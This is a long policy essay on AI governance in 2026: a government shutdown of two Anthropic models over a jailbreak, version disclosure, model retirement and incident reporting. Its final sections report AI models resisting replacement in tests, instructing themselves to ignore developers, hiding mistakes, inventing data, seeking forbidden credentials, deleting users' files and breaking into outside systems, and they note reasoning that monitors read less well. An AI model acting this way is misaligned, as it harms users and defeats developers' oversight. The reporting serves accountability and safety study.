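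Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. If that is right, the withdrawal did little to hinder attackers, who could have used another model. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but anyone with the Amazon report and access to those models could check it. The government's best argument is that three days after release, nobody could rule out a worse bypass than the narrow one already found. That might justify pausing the models for a few days of testing, but they were off for much longer.

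### What the shutdown cost customers

Fable 5 was unavailable for almost three weeks, although Anthropic's older models kept running. The American company Legion LegalTech sued the US government on 23 June, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Large European companies also lost access, and Fortune (2026) called them "collateral damage" in a dispute between the administration and Anthropic. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that the order also cut off allied governments.

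Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless coding requests, which is consistent with the sharp fall in Fable 5's score on one debugging benchmark when it returned.

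*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports further complaints about blocked questions on basic biology and about usage limits. During an introductory period, subscribers could spend only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and after that they had to buy credits for it. The service customers got back in July was somewhat different from the one they had lost in June.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

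Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI. It set up a voluntary framework for government review before release and expressly ruled out using it to create a licensing requirement. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article in the legal publication Lawfare, argues that the United States now has a licensing system in practice. The government had still not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether companies could share their models with foreign governments.

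Conner makes the fuller case in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, arguing that the government's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single one creates it. On 26 June, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. When Fable 5 returned, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the language of a licensing authority, writing that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

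Only one company received an order. OpenAI agreed to a request, and no published rule requires other developers to ask before they release a model. But a developer that has just seen a competitor lose its best product overnight has good reason to treat a request as an instruction. The present arrangement is also worse than a licence in one respect, because licensing normally comes with published criteria and a right of appeal, and developers currently have neither.

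It is also doubtful that the Commerce Department had the power to do this. The department told Anthropic by letter that it now needed a licence to export the two models, a method previously used for sales of advanced chips. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether answering a foreigner's prompt exports anything, since the user receives text but not the model's weights. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It might reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. But its earlier rules did not count potential access alone as a release of technology. Legion LegalTech's lawsuit raises this question, though a court may see less need to answer it now that the controls are gone.

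### Why nobody can recall published weights

Anthropic could obey the order within hours because both models ran on computers that it or its partners controlled. But when a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them has a complete copy that works without the developer. They can leave out the developer's filters, train the model further until it stops refusing, and pass it on. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that once weights are public, export controls can work only at particular chokepoints.

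The developer still has some useful things to do:

- **Warn users.** The notice should name the affected versions and describe the fault. It belongs on the download page, and the developer should also send it directly to companies that are known to host the model.
- **Publish a corrected version.** Users decide whether to install it, and many will not, just as some hospitals kept Epic's first sepsis model after the second came out. Epic at least knew who its customers were.
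- **Withdraw the faulty files from official download sites.** This stops newcomers and any software that fetches the model automatically, but not people who already have a copy. The page itself should stay up, because otherwise the warning disappears with the files.
- **Ask commercial hosts to stop serving the faulty version.** This may protect many people who use an open model through someone else's service and have never downloaded it.

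None of this will stop a determined abuser. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can partly make up for the loss of control by first running the model on its own servers for a few months, while it can still switch the model off. But after June 2026, a company in Europe might well prefer a slightly weaker model with published weights, because no government can switch it off overnight.

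### When to restrict, and who should decide

To decide whether to restrict a system whose fault it can't yet explain, a developer needs rough estimates of three quantities: the probability *p* that the fault is as serious as feared, the preventable harm *H* it would then do each day, and the daily burden *C* that the restriction would place on honest users. The restriction is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*. Nobody can measure these quantities exactly, but rough estimates would have been enough in both cases.

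With Grok, *p* was practically 1, because anyone could see the pictures. Honest users would have lost very little from a block on undressing real people. X should have imposed one immediately, and switched off all editing of photographs of people if the narrower block failed to stop the abuse. If that had been an overreaction, some users would have gone without a photo editor for a week, but the people in the pictures have no comparable way to undo what happened to them.

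With Fable 5, *H* should include only the harm that attackers could not have done with other models. That harm was small if Anthropic's tests were right, while *C* was very large. Anthropic could also have taken a narrower measure by widening Fable 5's existing filters for security requests for two weeks while it and the government studied the Amazon report. If Sacks's account is accurate, Anthropic should have offered this before the order arrived.

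Anthropic has since proposed a scale for judging jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale has four criteria: how much the technique adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it requires, and how easily others could find it. The scale is meant for cybersecurity, but the last two criteria also suit Grok, where the "technique" was a plain request that anyone on X could copy from another user's post. A common scale would be most useful if the companies agreed in advance what each score requires them to do.

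The developer should usually act first, since it has the logs and can change the system within minutes. But it loses money by restricting a popular product, so someone else needs the power to overrule it. Ofcom's process gives X a full chance to respond, but it has taken most of a year. The Commerce Department acted in an evening, and its letter did not give Anthropic specific details of the security concern. According to Rozenshtein, the department reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a Pentagon blacklisting, so many people suspected a grudge, and the secrecy made that suspicion hard to disprove.

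Anthropic, Rozenshtein and Conner all want Congress to create a proper legal process. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Conner would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. An emergency order could also expire after two weeks unless the agency had independent testers confirm the danger. The agency would have to keep the details of a working attack secret, but it could publish its reasons and the test results. The law should cover harm to individuals as well as threats to national security, because the people whose photographs Grok altered needed an order within hours far more than the Commerce Department did.

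## Silent updates, retired models and the records successors need

Independent testers can confirm that a system is dangerous, or that a repair worked, only if they know which version they are testing. Developers publish much more documentation about their models than they did a few years ago, but outsiders usually can't match it to the system that answers their requests. Once a developer retires a model, most outsiders can't test it.

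### From datasheets to system cards

In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a *datasheet* recording where the data came from, what it contains and what it is suitable for. A year later Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and others proposed the *model card*, a short summary of a model's characteristics, intended uses and test results. System cards also describe the safeguards around the model. They have become much longer. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 has about 40 pages, and Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 has more than 200.

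*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public authorities, points out that when documentation is poor, whoever adopts a model has to judge its risks. A town hall that wants a chatbot to answer residents' questions has neither the staff nor the access to do that. But even a 200-page model card doesn't help if it describes a different version from the one residents will use.

### The Silent Updates Scorecard

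In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) checked how well developers connect their documents to their live services. They scored nine developers on 29 questions about topics such as version names, changelogs, retirement and safety evaluations, using only public documents and ordinary access to each API (the interface through which customers' software calls a model). They assessed seven hosts on a separate set of four questions. The developers averaged 16.4 out of 37 points (44%). OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8.

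| What an outsider can find | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 |
| Safety results with numbers | 7 |
| Safety comparisons with earlier versions | 6 |
| A documented way to request one fixed snapshot | 5 |
| A list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| The exact snapshot that the developer evaluated | 1, in part |
| A usage policy tied to a model version | 0 |
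| A way to confirm that the evaluated system is the one in service | 0 |

The zero for usage policies matters little, because a developer can reasonably set the same rules for every model it serves. The last row matters more, because there is no public way to confirm that the weights, system prompt and filters behind an API response are the ones described in the system card. The response usually includes a model name, but the developer supplies that name.

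Even GPT-5, one of the best-documented models in the sample, has this problem. The system card gives safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but doesn't say whether either set belongs to gpt-5-2025-08-07, a snapshot offered through the API. If an auditor repeats one of the safety tests through the API and gets a worse result, they can't tell whether the card is wrong, the snapshot differs from the evaluated model, or OpenAI has changed a filter since August 2025. OpenAI will shut this snapshot down on 11 December 2026, and most outsiders will then be unable to repeat the test.

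Anthropic came closest to identifying the model version it had evaluated. In its card for Opus 4.7, the company says it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot, which customers can request by a fixed name. For some dangerous capabilities, though, it reports the highest score from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but it doesn't measure the model customers get.

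Aliases create a different problem, because the model behind a fixed name can change. DeepSeek's API has accepted the name deepseek-chat since May 2024, and over 19 months the company put ten releases behind it. A business that tested its product on deepseek-chat in 2024 and never changed its code would have been running on a new model about every two months. DeepSeek listed the releases in its public notes, so the updates were not strictly silent, but the business would have learned of them only by reading those notes.

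Some developers date and describe such changes. OpenAI recorded in its changelog that it moved the alias chat-latest to a newer snapshot on 7 October 2026, and wrote in its ChatGPT release notes that an update of 3 March 2026 reduced unnecessary caveats. Across the sample, however, changelogs cover launches and prices much better than changes in behaviour. Eight of the nine developers keep a changelog, but only three or four (the paper gives both figures) describe changes to existing models, and two flag safety-relevant changes. None of the seven that also run a chatbot discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses.

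The company hosting a model can also change how it runs. By default, Microsoft's Azure service runs OpenAI's models with a content filter that OpenAI's own API does not apply. Together AI publishes the numerical precision at which it runs the open model gpt-oss-120b, while Groq serves the same weights without stating it. A safety result from one host may therefore not hold on another.

One rater assigned all the scores. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported them but did not score the developers independently, so small gaps in the ranking mean little. Cohere, for example, is a point behind OpenAI but slightly ahead by percentage, because two questions about chatbots didn't apply to it. The zeros are more reliable, since the rater tried to disprove each one by searching for counterexamples.

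A model's terms of service may also restrict outsiders who want to test it. Cohere's terms forbid benchmarking. Five other developers forbid using their services to compete with them, and Abraham and Bucknall count these clauses as restrictions too. That is a broad reading, since a university researcher is not building a rival product. But in July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and the press reported that benchmarking was among Anthropic's concerns. Abraham and Bucknall want a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith, which would remove doubt about whether such testing is allowed and place little burden on developers.

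### How a content hash could help

A *hash* is a short string that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. With a common 256-bit hash, the chance that two different files match by accident is about 1 in 10⁷⁷.

Replicate, one of the seven hosts, identifies each version of a model by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available through its API. A tester can record the hash with the results and request the same version months later. Abraham and Bucknall found no equivalent at any other company, but Replicate shows that the method works in a commercial service.

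A developer could hash the weights, the system prompt, the filters and the settings separately, print the four hashes in the system card, and return the current ones with every response. If only the system prompt's hash changed, outsiders would know that the prompt was different without learning what it said. The developer should add secret random characters to the prompt before hashing it, because otherwise somebody might guess a short prompt and confirm the guess by hashing it.

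Customers of a closed model never receive its files, so they can't compute its hash and have to trust the company to run the version it names. Abraham and Bucknall therefore overstate what Replicate's hashes do when they say the hashes let an evaluator verify that the served version is bit-for-bit identical to the tested one. A published hash is still valuable because it commits the company to a precise claim. If a regulator later inspected the servers and found files with a different hash, the company could not blame a vague version name.

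A hash also can't show whether a change matters, because fixing a typo in the system prompt changes the hash as much as rewriting the whole prompt does.

### Three triggers for disclosure

European rules on general-purpose models refer to "material" or "substantial" changes but mostly leave open how large a change must be to qualify. Abraham and Bucknall instead propose three kinds of trigger, each with its own obligation.

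| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A benchmark score moves past a set limit, refusals change significantly on a fixed safety test, or a new dangerous capability appears | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
| Drift | Answers to a large fixed set of prompts shift past a set limit | Update the documentation |
| Component | The developer changes the system prompt, a filter, a retrieval system, routing, tools, the computing budget per answer or the tokenizer | Log the change publicly within a fixed period |

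The component trigger would probably do the most good for the least effort, because the developer only has to record what it already knows. In April 2026, Anthropic limited the length of Claude Code's answers, then removed the limit four days later. During those four days, a dated entry would have helped puzzled customers work out what to investigate.

It would not have helped with the routing error of August 2025, because nobody at Anthropic knew the routing was wrong. The drift trigger is meant to catch such changes, but at first the error affected too few requests for any practical set of test prompts to reveal it. A capability trigger might also have missed the sycophantic GPT-4o update, because OpenAI had no sycophancy test to include in it.

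Drift checks also raise false alarms. An hourly check that is wrong 1% of the time will produce about 88 false alarms a year for each model. If the developer acts only after two alarms in a row, and the errors are independent, the number falls to about one a year, but the developer learns of a real change an hour later. The alarm threshold should also depend on the size of the shift, because with enough prompts a statistical test will detect changes too small for any user to notice.

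Anthropic's API version of 21 October 2026 no longer accepts a temperature setting, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, so outside testers who use it for such checks can't set the temperature to zero to make the answers vary less. They can compensate by asking each question more times, which costs more.

Developers have several reasonable objections to the proposal:

- A company that knows which prompts the regulator uses can keep its answers to those prompts stable while everything else drifts. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly or giving trusted testers a secret set, and concede that neither fully solves the problem.
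- A public notice that a filter has changed may help attackers. The developer could log only the date, the type of component and the new hash, and describe the change later.
- A company that edits its prompts several times a day would produce a log too long for anyone to read. Customers could still search it by date when something goes wrong, which is when they need it.
- Thresholds and reporting windows add compliance costs, and the paper's numbers are only illustrations. Regulators would have to settle the real ones by trial.

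The triggers apply only to hosted systems, since a developer can't log what other people do to published weights.

### The Transparency Index

A broader survey suggests that disclosure has got worse. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from the sources of their training data to how they report misuse. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's three years, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

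These averages exaggerate the decline. The researchers rewrote the list of indicators between the two editions. Of the current indicators, 55 are new, only nine are unchanged, and several of the others are stricter. Four companies new to the Index scored poorly, and without them the 2025 average would have been about 49. Companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), only 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%, and the researchers had to compile six of the 13 reports themselves. But some companies did withdraw information. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

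Two people scored each indicator independently, disagreed on 138 of 1,300 scores, and settled the disagreements by discussion. If a second rater had disagreed as often on the Scorecard, more than two dozen of its scores would have been disputed.

All 13 companies publish a changelog, but six of them, including Meta, Amazon and xAI, publish no protocol for naming and retiring versions. Eight list the safeguards they add after initial training, and five of those explain which risk each safeguard addresses. Wan and colleagues note that without that explanation, outsiders have trouble working out why a safeguard exists or testing whether it works. A company's own engineers can have the same trouble a few years later if nobody wrote the reason down.

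### How much notice customers get

Developers retire old models mainly to free computing capacity for new ones. They first *deprecate* a model, which means it still works but has an end date. Customers then have to move to a replacement and repeat their tests.

| Model and service | Announced | Ended or ends | Notice in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2, Anthropic's API | 21 January 2025 | 21 July 2025 | 181 |
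| Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic's API | 19 February 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's API | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 |
| GPT-5, OpenAI's API | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 183 |
| GPT-4o, OpenAI's API | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 |
| GPT-4o, ChatGPT | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 |

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, and every notice since December 2025 has been between 60 and 62 days. An earlier version of its *Model Deprecations* page explained 60 days as a special arrangement for the Claude 1 models, which customers used less than the newer ones, but it has since become the normal period. Anthropic partly makes up for this by publishing the earliest date each current model could be retired, usually a year after release. Customers who check that date have more than 60 days to prepare, but they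 can't know whether the model will be retired then or much later.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires generally available models, three months for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews. But it gave API customers three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Its policy allows faster retirement for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI cited neither in the notice. A developer complained on OpenAI's forum of a shutdown "without required notice", and the complaint looks justified under the published policy.

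Sixty days is enough time to change a model name in a program, but very little for a hospital to run the replacement silently beside the old model, wait for patients' outcomes and check the results by age group.

### The two retirements of GPT-4o

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, without warning, when it released GPT-5. Willison wrote at the time that people who relied on the model for advice about their lives could find this "a sudden and unpleasant loss". After strong protests, OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. Some had told the company that they needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

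OpenAI (2026) gave the final notice on 29 January 2026, arguing that it had built what people liked about GPT-4o into its newer models and that only 0.1% of users still chose the old one each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. That assumption looks low, since ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, so the true number may be several times higher. The percentage may also understate demand, because OpenAI may have counted people on free accounts, who could no longer choose GPT-4o.

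Nairametrics (2026) recalled that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised ample notice. The *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision to retire GPT-4o a "calculated breach of trust". The people with the strongest personal attachment to the model got the shortest notice. Business customers could use it in their customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and API customers have it until January 2027.

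A critic quoted by VentureBeat argued that the campaign to save GPT-4o showed what was wrong with the model, which had catered to people so well that it shaped their behaviour. The model's history of sycophancy gives this view some support. But any users who had become dependent on GPT-4o were also the most likely to be hurt by a sudden withdrawal. OpenAI could have given them about six months' notice, without changing the retirement date, by announcing that date when it restored the model in August.

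### Preserving weights and recording models' answers

A developer can retire a model without deleting it. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model about its development and use before retiring it, and to store the answers with a report on the model's deployment.

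Anthropic gave several reasons. Some users value a particular model, and researchers need old models for comparison. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 took harmful actions to avoid replacement when it had no other options, and Anthropic hopes a gentler retirement process will make this less likely. Its most speculative reason is that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. The company did not promise to act on what the models say in their interviews.

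Anthropic has acted on some of its models' requests about retirement. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave mostly neutral answers about its own retirement but asked for a standard interview procedure and more support for users attached to a retiring model, and Anthropic then created both. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that paying subscribers can still use the model, that others can request it through the API, and that Anthropic would publish weekly essays by it for at least three months. Anthropic made no such promise for other models, because the cost of serving old models rises roughly in proportion to their number.

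Outside reactions were mostly favourable, with reservations. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praised the steps as going beyond anything at other laboratories, but wanted practical ways for people to keep using old models. *Model weight preservation* calls the promise a good precedent but questions whether storing weights does much directly for a model's welfare. The interviews are weak evidence of what a model prefers, if it prefers anything, and Anthropic acknowledges that the context can bias the answers.

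Preserving retired models also helps people investigate past harm. If a court or a researcher wants to know in 2030 why a chatbot gave dangerous advice in 2026, somebody has to be able to run the old system again. The weights alone won't be enough, because the system prompt, filters and serving software also shaped the answer. These take up very little space compared with the weights, so a developer that keeps the weights has no good reason to discard the rest. The developer has to guard the archive against theft, and deleting a sufficiently dangerous model might be safer than keeping it.

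### Models that outlive their retirement

A developer's retirement date often doesn't bind other hosts. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed the model until 10 September, 143 days later. Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)* listed a 23 August cutoff for existing customers. The retirement dates for Cohere's command-r-03-2024 on Cohere's own API and on Bedrock were about 11 months apart.

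A platform can also retire a model before its developer does. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* (2026) set 1 May as the end date for Claude Opus 4, more than six weeks before Anthropic's date. A Snowflake customer who had planned around Anthropic's announcement would have lost access to the model earlier than expected.

When hosts keep offering a model after its developer retires it, customers get more time to test a replacement, but the arrangement risks leaving nobody clearly responsible for the model. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3 Haiku on its own API, while Amazon and Google still hosted it but had not built it. If a researcher had found a new way past the model's safeguards that month, it might not have been clear which company should respond. The contract between developer and host should state who will investigate faults, warn customers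 and switch the model off after the developer retires it. Hosts should also display the developer's retirement date next to their own.

### What a handover record should contain

Models now change so often that the people who look after a product will regularly inherit decisions made for a model that no longer exists. They need a record that tells them at least the following:

- **Versions:** every snapshot, system prompt, filter and setting that went into service, with dates and hashes.
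- **Data:** where the training and tuning data came from, what is missing from it, and what the team must delete by when.
- **Test sets:** the prompts, the instructions for graders and the past results. OpenAI could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 after it had changed its simulation, so the old test settings belong here too.
- **Known faults:** what goes wrong, how often, and for whom.
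- **Failed fixes:** what the team tried and why it didn't work, so that successors don't spend a month trying it again.
- **Safeguards:** the reason for each one, and the condition under which somebody may remove it.

Teams most often leave out the last condition. The Anthropic engineers who removed a workaround in August 2025 knew why it was there, but with a written removal condition they could have known what to test first. Removal conditions also help users, because most safeguards block or delay some harmless requests, and without a rule for removing them, safeguards accumulate long after the faults are gone.

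Here is one entry for an invented product, a pharmacy chain's chatbot that answers parents' questions about children's medicines.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Safeguard | The filter holds back any dose in millilitres until the parent has typed in the strength printed on the bottle |
| Versions | Added on 3 March 2026 to model snapshot 2026-02-10, system prompt 41 and filter 7. Hashes are in the release log |
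| Reason | Paracetamol syrup comes in strengths of 120 mg and 250 mg per 5 ml, so a wrong guess can double the dose |
| Known fault | Without the filter, the model guessed the strength in 18 of 300 test conversations |
| Data | Most tuning examples mention only the weaker syrup. We suspect this is the cause but have not confirmed it |
| Test set | 300 conversations written by pharmacists, 100 each in English, Polish and Urdu, stored with version 3 of the grader's instructions. Never train on them |
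| Failed fix 1 | A line in the system prompt telling the model to ask for the strength. Errors fell from 6% to 2% in English but stayed at 6% in Polish |
| Failed fix 2 | Further training on 500 examples. Errors fell to 1%, but the model began asking for the strength of creams and plasters too |
| Cost | The filter delays about 4% of answers that would have been correct |
| Condition for removal | With the filter off, a new model makes no such error in 600 new test conversations, 200 per language. The filter then stays on for two weeks of real use, and a pharmacist finds no guessed strength among the answers it blocks |
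| Owner and review | Medicines safety team, at every change of model and by 3 September 2026 at the latest |

If 600 conversations contain no error, the team can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 0.5%, compared with 6% when it added the filter. Each language has only 200 of those conversations, which raises its limit to 1.5%, so the entry also requires two weeks of real use. Leaving the filter on during those weeks lets the pharmacist see the new model's mistakes before any parent does. The 600 conversations have to be new because engineers may have tuned the replacement, even unintentionally, to do well on the old 300.

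The team should keep the record somewhere it controls. OpenAI scheduled its tools for storing prompts and running evaluations to shut down on 30 November 2026, so customers with their only copies there had to move them. Keeping a copy of the test set in the team's own archive would also let the team use it after switching to another developer's model.

Company lawyers may object that a list of known faults would help anyone who sues, and it could if the company listed a fault and did nothing. But a company that can show when it found the fault, what it tried and why it kept the filter is in a better position than one whose engineers have to reconstruct all this from memory. The record will also contain details that attackers could use, so the full version should stay inside the company. Deployers should get a shorter version that gives the fault, the safeguard and the condition for removing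 the safeguard.

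## How OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed failures and limitations in 2026

A deployer may get an account of each known fault and its safeguard, but chatbot users usually get one line warning that the chatbot can make mistakes. The warning is the same for a cake recipe and a drug dose, so it doesn't help users decide which answers to check.

### What makes a stated limitation useful

Users can act on a limitation if the developer states when the system fails, how often it fails, what the consequence is, and what to do about it. OpenAI gave the first two in its August 2026 system card, which reported that 9.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies broke policy in difficult simulated conversations about self-harm. A charity that runs a helpline chatbot could pass such conversations to a person. It would also want examples, because a reply that breaks policy may be anything from clumsy to dangerous.

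OpenAI has also disclosed that Astra's written reasoning reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour than before, as Fortune (2026) reports. This matters to any business that relies on automated monitors to read an agent's reasoning and stop it before it does damage. Developers need both this finding and the advice in a separate OpenAI document, *Misalignment monitoring*, which warns that monitoring can miss problems and recommends human approval for consequential actions.

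Warning users in advance may not be enough. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files and entire databases without their consent, although OpenAI had warned of potential risks, according to the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press coverage. A warning about deletion protects users only if they see it before giving the model access, and it works better if it includes advice to make a backup first.

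Developers can also fail to act on their own warnings. Claude models got into other organisations' computer systems during tests in 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to poor operational security, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described the last two in system cards, yet it ran the models without their usual cybersecurity safeguards in a third party's test environment that was connected to the internet by mistake.

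### OpenAI's six incidents and its new deadlines

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published reports on six incidents of *misalignment*, in which a model pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, describe them for Axios:

- An unreleased Astra model wrote instructions to itself to ignore messages from its developers. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries.
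- During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to conceal mistakes and invent missing data.
- A model looked for credentials it had no permission to use, then made up earnings figures when it couldn't find the real ones.
- Models twice uploaded material to public websites without asking the user.
- Models exchanged answers between training tasks that OpenAI meant to keep separate.
- Agents working together put a workbook online, despite instructions to use only local files.

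OpenAI announced a process for handling such cases in future. Any employee can flag a suspected incident, and the safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI promises to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Employees who want an incident disclosed but are overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

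The third track takes longer and is for larger investigations, mostly complex cases that involve other organisations. The promise is therefore weakest where people outside OpenAI are most likely to need a warning. The company says it may issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but does not commit to doing so. Security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can also delay the details.

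These deadlines are voluntary. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that the industry had no common framework with explicit disclosure standards. In *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, the analyst Lian Jye Su called the process "internal and voluntary" but a step in the right direction.

### Why faults found in training matter to users

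OpenAI discovered all six incidents during training or evaluation, so none of them shows that a released product harmed a customer. Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than the released product. Stan (2026) points out in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that Anthropic's models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of released products because such evaluations are meant to test models without them.

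But the training that produced these habits also produces the models people use. About two months after GPT-5.6 Sol's general release, OpenAI disclosed that models had tried to hide mistakes and invent data during Sol's training. Further training may have removed the habit before release, but someone who had used Sol to fill gaps in a company's accounts would still have wanted to know, because invented figures look much like real ones.

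A test can also harm people who have never used the product. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access and without the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. That is 21%, but the sample is small and the underlying rate could be from about 11% to 35%. Customers can't apply this figure to ordinary use, but it is very useful to laboratories planning similar tests because the paper also describes the test conditions and the consequences. AISI has since stopped enabling internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests.

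### How long disclosure took

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made public several failures that had happened much earlier.

| Event | When it happened | First public account from the company | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models | From 11 July 2026 | 21 July | 10 days |
| OpenAI's agents wrote thousands of posts on a German wiki | From 24 May 2026 | 5 September | 104 days |
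| The earliest of OpenAI's six incidents | October 2025 | 16 September | About 11 months |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into outside systems | January 2026 | 9 September | More than 7 months |
| Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons were off for some contractors | For 11 months | 14 August | At least 11 months from the start |

Each gap combines the time a company took to notice a problem with the time it then took to tell the public. In the Hugging Face case, the second delay seems short. A security alert on 19 July led to an investigation, and OpenAI disclosed its involvement two days later. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team had seen agents communicating and gaining forbidden internet access in late May, about six weeks before the break-in. The leaders who handled a related security incident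 on 5 July did not know how significant the agents' communication was. The new right to flag incidents might have got the warning to them if it had existed in May and the team had recognised what it saw as a warning.

Anthropic took months to find the January incident, then disclosed it within weeks. Its first search, covering about 141,000 transcripts, found three other incidents, which it announced on 30 July. The search missed the January incident because it overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access. Staff noticed the omission in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then searched about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (1.9%) that an initial scan had flagged for signs of internet access, and found the same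 four incidents and nothing else as serious.

A deadline that starts when reviewers classify an incident would have done little to help in the January case. An outside evaluator helped because it needed the records. The wider search is reassuring about this kind of incident, but one of Anthropic's own models did the reviewing, and the search would have missed harm that left no trace of internet access.

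OpenAI's dates are harder to interpret. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* says the company observed the six behaviours in the last six months, which would mean since mid-March, but Axios dates the earliest to October. Both can be right if OpenAI noticed the October event months later. Publishing when each incident occurred and when it was discovered would show whether this is what happened.

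Outsiders were the first to disclose the wiki incident. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on a software developers' site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI confirmed the incident the day after the researchers published and acknowledged that it had not disclosed it. In a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, the company said it was "past time" to set standards for sharing such incidents. Without a standard, OpenAI didn't have to disclose the incident, but it could have chosen to.

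### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic disclosed in its risk report for February to July 2026 that filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, and it revised its February verdict on biological and chemical weapons as a result (Constantin, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that the company had not noticed the gap earlier. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists four limitations of its argument about misalignment, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

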